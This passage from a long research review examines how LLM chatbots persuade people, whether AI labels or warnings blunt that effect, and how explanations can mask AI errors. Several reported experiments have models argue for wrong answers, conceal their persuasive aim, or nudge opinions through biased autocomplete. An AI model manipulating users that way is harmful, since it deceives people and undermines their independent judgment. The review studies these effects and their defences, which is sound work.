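In one of their experiments, 100 students did puzzles in which they chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Those with AI help received six correct answers and four wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, students who also saw an LLM's written explanation found the correct answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who instead saw the AI's estimated probability for each option.

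This is only tentative evidence that explanations hide errors. The researchers initially presented their findings as a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. In their more cautious revision, they report that differences in catching errors across the four kinds of AI support were not statistically significant (*p* = .055). Each group had only 20 students, so the two percentages represent 13 and 30 successes out of 80. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

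A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation more clearly by showing the answer first. The explanation made students more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the image. Confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation.

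The third experiment had the opposite result. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. Those who saw its explanations caught 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. The students who saw explanations also answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, more than the AI's 60%. The reported test statistics for accuracy and for catching errors are identical, possibly because of a copying mistake, so the advantage in accuracy is the safer finding.

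Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the problem may explain the difference. An LSAT question is a short text, so a reader can check each step of a written explanation against it. In a visual puzzle, the reader first has to translate the words back into shapes. But the experiments also used different AI models and explanations, so they can't isolate the cause.

Other studies suggest that explanations help less when people have nothing to compare them with. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, sometimes with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations made participants follow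 the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but did not make them more accurate.

Experienced judges may have the same problem. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of people who screened real entries to a competition for social projects. An LLM's recommendations improved their decisions, but adding explanations only made them follow the recommendations more and challenge the wrong ones less. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made 257 medical students 6.3 percentage points more accurate when an AI's diagnosis was correct, but less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations like these therefore help overall only if the AI is right often enough.

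Explanations do not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw an explanation of an AI's verdict or of its uncertainty were no more confident in their decisions than people who saw neither. An explanation's content also matters. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI's help, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%.

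An explanation is therefore most likely to help when readers can test it against something they already have, such as the text of a question or their own firm knowledge. Otherwise, they can judge little more than whether it is coherent, and a false explanation can be coherent too. Readers of political arguments are often in this position. Someone who hears that a flat tax raised revenue in another country can ask whether that is a good reason to adopt one, but usually can't tell during the chat whether the claim is true or what the chatbot has left out. They are also unlikely to get the prompt feedback from which Jones and colleagues' participants learned to doubt a bad adviser.

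## Does the same argument persuade more when people think a machine wrote it?

According to the strong claim, a machine persuades people more than a person would because it seems neutral. To test this, researchers have to separate who wrote the words from who people think wrote them.

### Separating the words from the label

Suppose researchers collect some messages written by a machine and some written by a person. They label half of each set as a machine's work and the other half as a person's. The table shows how far each combination of author and label might shift readers towards a policy.

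| | Labelled as a machine's | Labelled as a person's |
|---|---|---|
| Words by a machine | 10 points | 12 points |
| Words by a person | 5 points | 7 points |

*These numbers are invented.*

The source effect is the difference within a row, where the words stay the same. It is 10 − 12 = −2 points for the machine's words and 5 − 7 = −2 for the person's, so the machine label makes a message slightly less persuasive. The content effect is the difference within a column, where the label stays the same. It is 10 − 5 = 5 points under the machine label and 12 − 7 = 5 under the person label, so the machine writes more persuasive messages.

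If the researchers label everything truthfully, the machine wins by 10 − 7 = 3 points, even though its label reduced its effect by 2. It would win by the same margin if its words were no better than the person's and its label added 3 points. Only this second case would fit the strong claim, but a truthfully labelled contest gives the same result in both. Even in the second case, the label might work by suggesting expertise rather than neutrality.

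Some researchers try to remove the source effect by not telling people who they are talking to, but this works only partly because people guess. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants recognised an AI opponent about three times out of four, but they identified a human opponent no better than chance.

### The same words under different labels

Most experiments that swap the labels use text written by an LLM, so they cover only the top row of the table. That row is the more useful one because chatbots write their own messages.

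In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues asked 506 people about a conspiracy theory they believed and 449 about another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers described the model to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", and varied whether it wrote in a neutral or a human-like tone. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 12%, or 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 6%, or 5 points. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

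An "expert" could be a human or an AI. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. The two labels may have seemed more alike than the researchers intended. However, beliefs also changed by similar amounts whether people thought they had talked with a human or an AI.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model accounts for the data than another. The model without the label and tone did better by about 518,000 to 1. This ratio is less decisive than it looks, because the simpler model left out six terms at once, including every interaction between label, tone and type of belief. A Bayes factor penalises a model for each term it doesn't need, so the ratio doesn't measure how large an effect the label alone might have.

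Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) give a more informative estimate in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In 2024, they had 1,601 Americans read an LLM-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies that few people had firm views on, so that the messages could shift opinions. Some participants read that the author was "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others that it was "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy", and the rest read nothing about the author.

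Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human expert label, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.9 to 0.8). Given the upper end of that interval, if the AI label has any advantage over the human expert label, it is probably less than one point, or under a tenth of the average rise. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0).

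Some evidence suggests that an AI label makes a message slightly less persuasive. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who did not believe the labels, the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.8 points, with an interval that only just included zero (−3.7 to 0.1). Older participants also responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human one. But both labels claimed expertise, which people may take more seriously in a person than in a machine, so the difference might change with plain "AI" and "human" labels.

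In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel and colleagues (2025) had 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief talk with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. They described the partner as ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow respondent who disagreed with the participant. The conversations reduced certainty under all three descriptions, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate belief.

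The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not. People should suspect bias in a stranger who has already taken the other side, so if seeming neutral made a machine more persuasive, the ChatGPT label should have done better. Participants who thought AI was objective or knowledgeable also did not respond noticeably more to the ChatGPT label. Goel concludes in Tech Policy Press that the strength of the content may matter more than who people think is presenting it.

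Labeling a message as AI-written can make little difference to its influence, even when the message is misleading. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports that misleading information about trickle-down economics influenced readers whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot and colleagues found that people were clearly less persuaded when they thought they were talking with an AI. Belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by 7.1 points in that group, and by 5.9 points more among people who thought they were talking with a person. In a control group that chatted about the fire service, belief rose by 0.8 points.

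The size of the penalty is uncertain. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. Those 87 may have been more suspicious in general, and so harder to persuade. If they had stayed and changed their beliefs only as much as the AI-label group did, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 5.9.

In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI (*d* = 0.52), and this difference statistically accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points. The direction of cause and effect is uncertain, as in Lu and colleagues' mediation analysis, but the result fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is biased. Perceived neutrality may well help a speaker, as the explanation-machine effect requires, but in this experiment it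 favored the supposed human.

### Expert persuaders against machines

If the label gives a machine little or no advantage, its success against human persuaders should come mainly from what it writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg, Caroline Wagner and colleagues, reports the largest contest so far, and its results support this. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

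In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers told the AI to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in their earlier study. They did not tell participants whether the chat partner was human.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
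|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. The other leads come from an analysis that combines the first three.*

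The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance of beating the AI. The top performers had advanced through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations, though here they had to type. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

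For the coaching, 43 debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also look at their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could be due to chance.

The researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

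This doesn't rule out an advantage from seeming like a machine. The slower AI was still a machine, but participants had to guess what they were talking to, and they rated the slower AI as 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. If seeming like a machine had helped the AI, slowing it down might have removed some of that help too.

The human persuaders' results make this less likely. Among both humans and AIs, the groups that made more checkable claims persuaded people more, and the number of claims accounted for about 90% of the variation between groups. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was small and could be due to chance. Facts therefore seem to persuade people when they come from a person too, which most earlier experiments on facts could not show. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the number of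 claims, so other features of the longer messages may have contributed.

The researchers suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may also have left people less opportunity to examine its claims and think of objections. That would reduce counterarguing even among people who thought the AI was thoroughly biased, which is another reason why a drop in counterarguing is not enough to show that people see a machine as neutral.

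### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 professional fundraisers to raise donations. The fundraisers were canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. The AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. So the AI's advantage can extend from opinions to actions, though the sums were small. The AI can also do well when its purpose is fairly obvious, since people are unlikely to see a request for money as neutral explanation.

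Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about. The largest difference was in helping people form a plan to give. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so they don't show which of the seven mattered.

The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

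### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

Unlike opinions about policy, quiz answers can be marked right or wrong, so researchers can see whether a persuader makes people more or less accurate. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) had people answer ten questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

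| | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Answered correctly after truthful persuasion | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Answered correctly after deceptive persuasion | 55.1% | 62.4% |

*People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly.*

Claude's lead was about three times as large when it argued for wrong answers as when it argued for correct ones. One reason may be that most people chose the correct answer when someone argued for it, which left less room for a difference.

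Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 percentage points and falling by about one point with each question, while the humans stayed equally persuasive throughout. The fall was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer despite its arguments, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

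Quiz takers were therefore quicker to discount the machine than the person. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine's apparent neutrality lowers people's guard for long. Liu and colleagues point out that the LLM's messages had more repetitive sentence patterns and rhetoric, so people may have come to recognise them as tactics, which is how persuasion knowledge should work. But the analysis was exploratory, and people who resisted Claude once may have been harder to persuade in general.

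A second LLM, DeepSeek v3, had a smaller advantage over human persuaders. People followed it 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the humans on the same types of question, and the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek did have a clear advantage when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders took part in the earlier experiment, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them and DeepSeek. Still, if the advantage came from being a machine, it would be odd for one model to have a clear advantage overall and the other hardly any.

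Claude's messages averaged 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words that express complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests that these words may also explain part of Claude's lead. But in the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won. Confident wording may matter more in a quick quiz, where people mainly need to know which answer to pick.

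### Combining the contests

The LLMs' lead over humans disappears when researchers pool studies comparing the two. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was close to zero, at *g* = 0.02 in favour of the LLMs (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where *g* is a version of *d* corrected for small samples.

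The results behind the average varied a lot, and chance accounts for only about a quarter of that variation. The average is also weak evidence about current models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2025, before the contest with debaters and canvassers, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

Single messages and conversations might also give different results. The format had no clear effect by itself, but LLMs did much better in conversations when the analysis also included the topic and the model. Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could be due to chance, because they analyzed several factors at once with only 12 results. It does fit the finding that an AI's advantage depends on how much it can write, since a 200-word message gives it little room to outdo a person.

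The meta-analysis also can't measure the source effect, because Hölbling and colleagues compared text by LLMs with text by humans without recording whether readers knew who had written it. In some of the studies, such as Bai and colleagues', most readers took the LLM for a human. The average therefore mixes comparisons within a column of the invented table with comparisons between opposite corners.

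A smaller study suggests that disclosure doesn't necessarily make a machine less persuasive than a human. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin, Kleinman and colleagues (2025) compared LLMs with human partners in Hebrew, using written paragraphs and Telegram chats. According to Liu and colleagues, the LLMs were as persuasive as the humans, even though people knew the LLMs were artificial. But with 200 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

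### Why the label experiments disagree

The experiments that swap the labels have found an advantage for the machine, no difference and a penalty.

| Study | Format | Topic | Human alternative | Outcome | Result for the machine label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | One-way | Healthcare, vaccines, guns | Participant, expert, influencer or advocacy group | Mainly openness | Advantage |
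| Tomaino and Jung | Conversation | Matters of opinion, such as when to exercise | Another participant | Attitude | Advantage |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conversation | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | Expert | Belief | No clear difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | One-way | Little-discussed policies | Policy expert | Attitude | No clear difference |
| Goel and colleagues | Conversation | False or unsupported beliefs | Expert or fellow respondent | Belief | No clear advantage over a fellow respondent |
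| Ballot and colleagues | Conversation | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Belief | Penalty |

All three results occurred in conversations, so the format does not explain the pattern. In Tomaino and Jung's study, the machine had an advantage in conversation but lost it when people received a one-way message. Other machines had no advantage even in conversation.

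The choice of outcome measure explains more, since Lu and colleagues mostly measured openness rather than attitude change. Among the experiments that measured attitudes or beliefs, only Tomaino and Jung's favoured the machine label. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked people whether they would share the message, as Lu and colleagues did, and found no advantage for the AI.

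That difference may depend on whom the AI was compared with. When Lu and colleagues asked about sharing, they compared the AI with an influencer and an advocacy group, whose motives are easy to suspect. Gallegos and colleagues compared AI with a policy expert. Ballot and colleagues' supposed humans had even less obvious reason to take sides, since their cover stories presented them as people practising how to talk about difficult subjects. The AI did worse than these supposed humans, in a comparison close to the stricter test of neutrality, where the alternative to the machine is a person with no visible interest in the outcome.

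The topic probably matters as well. Tomaino and Jung found that an AI had an advantage over an ordinary participant, but Goel and colleagues, who made the same comparison, did not. Tomaino and Jung's participants discussed matters of opinion, while Goel and colleagues' participants held false or unsupported beliefs, often about politics. People may be much more willing to accept a machine's opinion on morning exercise than to let it correct them about an election. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are especially wary of AI when the subject is health, where a mistake could harm them.

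Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people have become more cautious about LLMs since the earlier experiments. YouGov's polls show that Americans' trust in AI to make unbiased decisions changed little between 2025 and 2026, so growing caution seems less likely to explain a large penalty. However, the polls cover only two years and are about decisions rather than conversations.

All of these explanations were proposed after the results were known, and six studies are too few to tell which is right. A better experiment would take one message on each of several topics and attribute it to an AI, an advocate, an expert or a person with no stake. It would measure openness and attitude change. If the machine's advantage depends on people's suspicion of the human source, it should be largest against the advocate and disappear against the person with no stake, whatever the topic.

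### What is left of the strong claim

People probably do not reliably change their minds more when they think a machine wrote the argument. Tomaino and Jung's result is the best evidence that they sometimes do, but this seems to happen because arguing with a machine feels futile rather than because the machine seems neutral.

A narrower claim is still plausible. People may give a machine a fairer hearing than a human who obviously wants to win. This could matter in politics and advertising, where the human is often a campaigner or a salesperson. But a fairer hearing may not change minds more, and the advantage might not last once people connect the machine with the campaign behind it. None of the six studies compared a machine and a person after telling people that both had the same persuasive aim, which is the comparison needed to support the strong claim.

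## What happens when people are told that the machine is trying to persuade them

The weak claim is that people who know a machine is trying to change their view still shift somewhat. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by telling some participants about the persuasion before they chatted with an LLM. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment compared an identity label with a disclosure of intent to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that LLMs in general can be instructed to persuade. In both experiments, participants who had read about the persuasion still moved in the chatbot's direction, but only about half as far as the others.

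### What researchers told participants

Most earlier experiments are a limited test of the weak claim, because participants had to work out the chatbot's purpose for themselves.

| Study | What the researchers told participants |
|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policies | The study might involve a conversation with an AI |
| Lin and colleagues, election candidates | An AI would try to persuade them |
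| DiGiuseppe and Robison, economic beliefs | In some groups, that AI or ChatGPT might be biased |
| Liu and colleagues, quiz | The partner could be a human or an AI, and might not be helpful |
| The contest with debaters and canvassers | Nothing about whether the partner was human |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, British policies | A campaign was behind the chat; a third of participants also read the chatbot's aim and instructions |
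| Orchinik and Rand, American politics | In some groups, that LLMs can have instructions to persuade; some participants also read which way this one would argue |

Lin and colleagues gave their participants the clearest notice in the earlier studies that the AI was trying to persuade them. But every participant knew this, so the experiment can't show how much further people would have moved without knowing. To measure the effect of knowing, researchers have to tell some people about the AI's aim and not others.

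### An identity label compared with an intent disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026. One group saw no notice. A second group saw an identity label, a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the chat partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. A third group saw the same card with the intent disclosure added, which gave the chatbot's aim and instructions and stated that it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions to persuade participants. The server that ran the chatbot had no record of which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to the notice.

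People moved 12.6 points towards the policy when they saw no notice, 13.1 points when they saw the identity label and 6.3 points when they saw the intent disclosure. Once the researchers accounted for people's starting positions, the label made a difference of 0.06 points. A result like this can mean that an experiment is too small to detect an effect, so the researchers had decided in advance to call the label ineffective only if they could rule out effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The 90% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 2.1, which met that standard.

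The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the identity label (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Compared with no notice, it reduced the shift by an estimated 2 points or more for each of the 60 policies, although the statistical method pulls the estimates for individual policies towards the average.

After the chat, participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For persuasion knowledge, for example, they rated whether their partner had been trying to influence their opinion. For counterarguing, they rated whether they had looked for flaws and argued against the chatbot's points in their heads.

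| Rating (1–7) | No notice | Identity label | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Counterarguing | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Perceived manipulation | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Anger | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |

*Estimates for a participant who started at 50 out of 100 on the policy.*

The intent disclosure raised persuasion knowledge, counterarguing and perceived manipulation, and it made people feel about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. The small rise in anger could be due to chance. Theories of reactance usually treat anger as part of the urge to resist, so these results fit better with the idea that a warning protects people by making them argue back than with the idea that it makes them defend their freedom.

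Even without a notice, persuasion knowledge was above the middle of the scale, so many participants already had some sense that the chatbot was meant to influence them. The disclosure confirmed it. Yet perceived manipulation stayed below the middle of the scale, even among people who had read that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim.

Participants rated how much they had argued back after giving their final attitude, so people who had not changed their minds may have concluded that they must have argued back. The transcripts provide a check, because people wrote their messages before the final rating. The researchers searched for phrases such as "not convinced" and "I doubt", and found at least one in the messages of 15.5% of people who saw the intent disclosure, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice and 7.5% of those who saw the label. This supports the link between knowing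 the chatbot's aim and arguing back, but it doesn't prove that arguing back caused the smaller shift in attitude, since people whom the chatbot failed to persuade would also have had more reason to object.

The participants who knew the chatbot's aim still paid attention. They wrote slightly more messages than those without a notice (3.4 compared with 3.0) and spent longer in the conversation.

### A warning about LLMs in general

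In their general warning, Orchinik and Rand told participants that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may present information selectively. This warning did not describe the particular chatbot. A specific warning, which they used only in their second study, added that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" (or disagree) with a particular statement.

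In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged participants' answers to four questions about housing and zoning with their choice of whether a $100 donation should go to a charity that works against gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. The general warning reduced participants' movement towards the LLM's side by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9).

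In the second study, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific warning by 3.5. Both estimates were near the threshold for statistical significance, and the interval for the general warning just included zero (−0.04 to 6.5).

The researchers found no significant difference between the general warning and the specific one, which named the chatbot's aim. The reported test implies a margin of error of about 3 points in either direction, almost as large as the effect of either warning, so the specific warning could be twice as effective as the general one or much less effective.

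Combining both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the shift by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), and that the general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. A general warning therefore seems to help people apply what they already know about chatbots to the conversation they are having.

The warnings had no clear effect on people's trust in generative AI overall. On a 100-point scale, trust fell by 0.8 points more among people who saw a warning than among those who didn't (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 2.4). People seem to have become more careful about the conversation they were warned about without thinking much worse of the technology.

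### Why a reduction of 2 points can be about half

Orchinik and Rand also report a combined reduction of 2.06 points. People without a warning moved 8.42 points on average, and 48% of that is about 4 points. The two reductions don't match because the figures are separate averages that weight the two studies differently.

The first study had hundreds of people for each combination of warning and argument style. The second had only about 27 for each combination of warning and topic, so its estimates are much less precise. An average weighted by precision therefore depends mostly on the first study when it combines reductions in points, and the result of 2.06 is close to that study's 1.8. The average shift without a warning varied so much between studies and topics that the calculation combining those shifts probably weights them more evenly.

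Dividing the average reduction by the average shift can misstate a warning's effect if the two averages weight the studies differently. Suppose a warning cuts the shift from 4 points to 2 in one study and from 12 points to 6 in another, halving it both times. If the first study gets 90% of the weight in the average reduction, that average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points. If both studies count equally towards the average shift, that average is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a reduction of 30%, although the warning removed 50% of the shift in each study.

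Orchinik and Rand's 48.1% avoids this problem because they calculated a percentage for each combination and then averaged the percentages. But this method could make the combined percentage somewhat too high. If people without a warning shift a lot on some topic by chance, the warning seems to remove a larger percentage of the shift there, and that estimate gets more weight because it also looks more precise. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but the interval around 48.1% is probably too narrow.

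### How much persuasion is left

On the reported figures, 50% of the shift remained with the British intent disclosure (6.3 of 12.6 points) and 52% with the American warnings. Neither experiment had an untreated group, so some of each shift may be drift. If people drift *D* points towards the chatbot's side, the share of the chatbot's influence that survives a notice is

(shift with the notice − *D*) / (shift without it − *D*).

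Drift lowers the surviving share because the same number of points must be subtracted from both the shift with a notice and the larger shift without one. With 4 points of drift, for example, the British share would fall from 50% to (6.3 − 4) / (12.6 − 4), or 27%. Drift of 6.3 points would leave no effect with a notice and only 6.3 points without one, but Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier study had found effects of at least 10.1 points on the same policies against a control group. Some of those earlier effects will have been large partly by chance, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies with large effects, but drift is still unlikely to explain all of the shift that remained with a notice.

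Drift is a bigger problem for the American figure. Orchinik and Rand's LLMs argued against each participant's initial position unless it was near the middle of the scale, so when an unusually extreme first answer moved back towards the middle by chance, it counted as movement towards the LLM's side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued for the assigned policy whatever people thought of it, so such random changes should mostly cancel out. Orchinik and Rand point out that their before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion, although the comparison between people with and without a warning is sound.

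The British figure also includes people who missed or forgot the notice. Only 79.1% of those shown the intent disclosure could correctly recall it at the end. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who took it in. If these people would otherwise have moved 13.1 points, like the average person with the identity label, they still moved about 4.5 points, or roughly a third as far. The 8.6-point estimate assumes the disclosure had no effect on people who couldn't recall it. If it made them more cautious too, the estimate is too high.

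The notice may have changed what people reported as well as what they thought. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. If so, more persuasion survived than the ratings suggest. About half is therefore the best estimate for people who see a notice, and a third is plausible for those who remember it, though either figure supports the weak claim.

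### Why some persuasion survives

One possible reason is that facts remain informative even when a persuader supplies them. Knowing that someone is citing a study to persuade them gives people reason to suspect that other studies disagree, but it doesn't make the study false. It therefore makes sense for people to give a persuader's facts less weight without ignoring them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much people might reasonably discount evidence from someone trying to persuade them. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a policy works. A neutral analyst picks one study at random, and it would support the policy 70% of the time if the policy works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. After hearing of a supportive study, the listener should be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 70% confident. A campaigner searches for a supportive study and would find one 90% of the time if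 the policy works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The same study should now make the listener 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% confident. Knowing the campaigner's aim halves the change from 20 points to 10, and the remaining change is justified. The calculation is the same whether the campaigner is a human or a chatbot.

Some evidence fits this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot made about two checkable claims per message regardless of which notice people had seen, and an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of them accurate. So people who knew the chatbot's aim still received plenty of accurate information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions, but they did not tell people about the AI's aim before the conversation.

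If facts were the main reason persuasion survives a warning, warnings should weaken emotional appeals more than factual arguments. Orchinik and Rand used both in their first study and found no sign that the percentage reduction in persuasion varied across the 32 combinations of warning, topic and argument style. This is only weak evidence against the facts explanation, because just two of the combinations differ in argument style and the test covered all 32 together. GPT-4.1 may also have included some facts in its emotional appeals.

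Another possible reason is that people discount the machine's arguments too little. This is hard to test in politics, where nobody can say how far an argument should move someone, but easier with quiz questions, which have correct answers. Liu and colleagues warned quiz takers that their partner might not be helpful. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers' accuracy still fell from 70.2% to 55.1%, so they would have done better to ignore it. However, the warning was vaguer than telling them the partner's intent, and people who know the aim for certain may discount more.

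People may also think that persuasion works only on others. Someone who feels immune could read the disclosure, believe it and see no need to argue back. Neither of the main experiments asked participants whether they felt immune. The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments with writing assistants, in which most people denied being influenced even though the researchers measured an effect.

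None of these reasons requires people to see a machine as neutral. Telling people that it is trying to persuade them should make it seem less neutral, so perceived neutrality better explains the persuasion that the notice removed than the persuasion that remained. Some participants may still have thought the chatbot was fair, since few felt that it had tried to manipulate them. But a person who openly argues for a policy using accurate facts might seem equally fair. Testing this would require a human persuader with the same disclosed aim, and neither experiment included one.

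### Writing assistants and warnings that failed

Warnings have not worked for every kind of AI persuasion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

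Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, later tested whether a warning would help. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments with 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, which they could add by pressing tab. Their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone, equivalent to about 12 points on a 0–100 scale.

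Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions were influenced by them. The suggestions also had more effect than a list of the AI's arguments that another group read before writing, so information alone does not seem to explain the shift.

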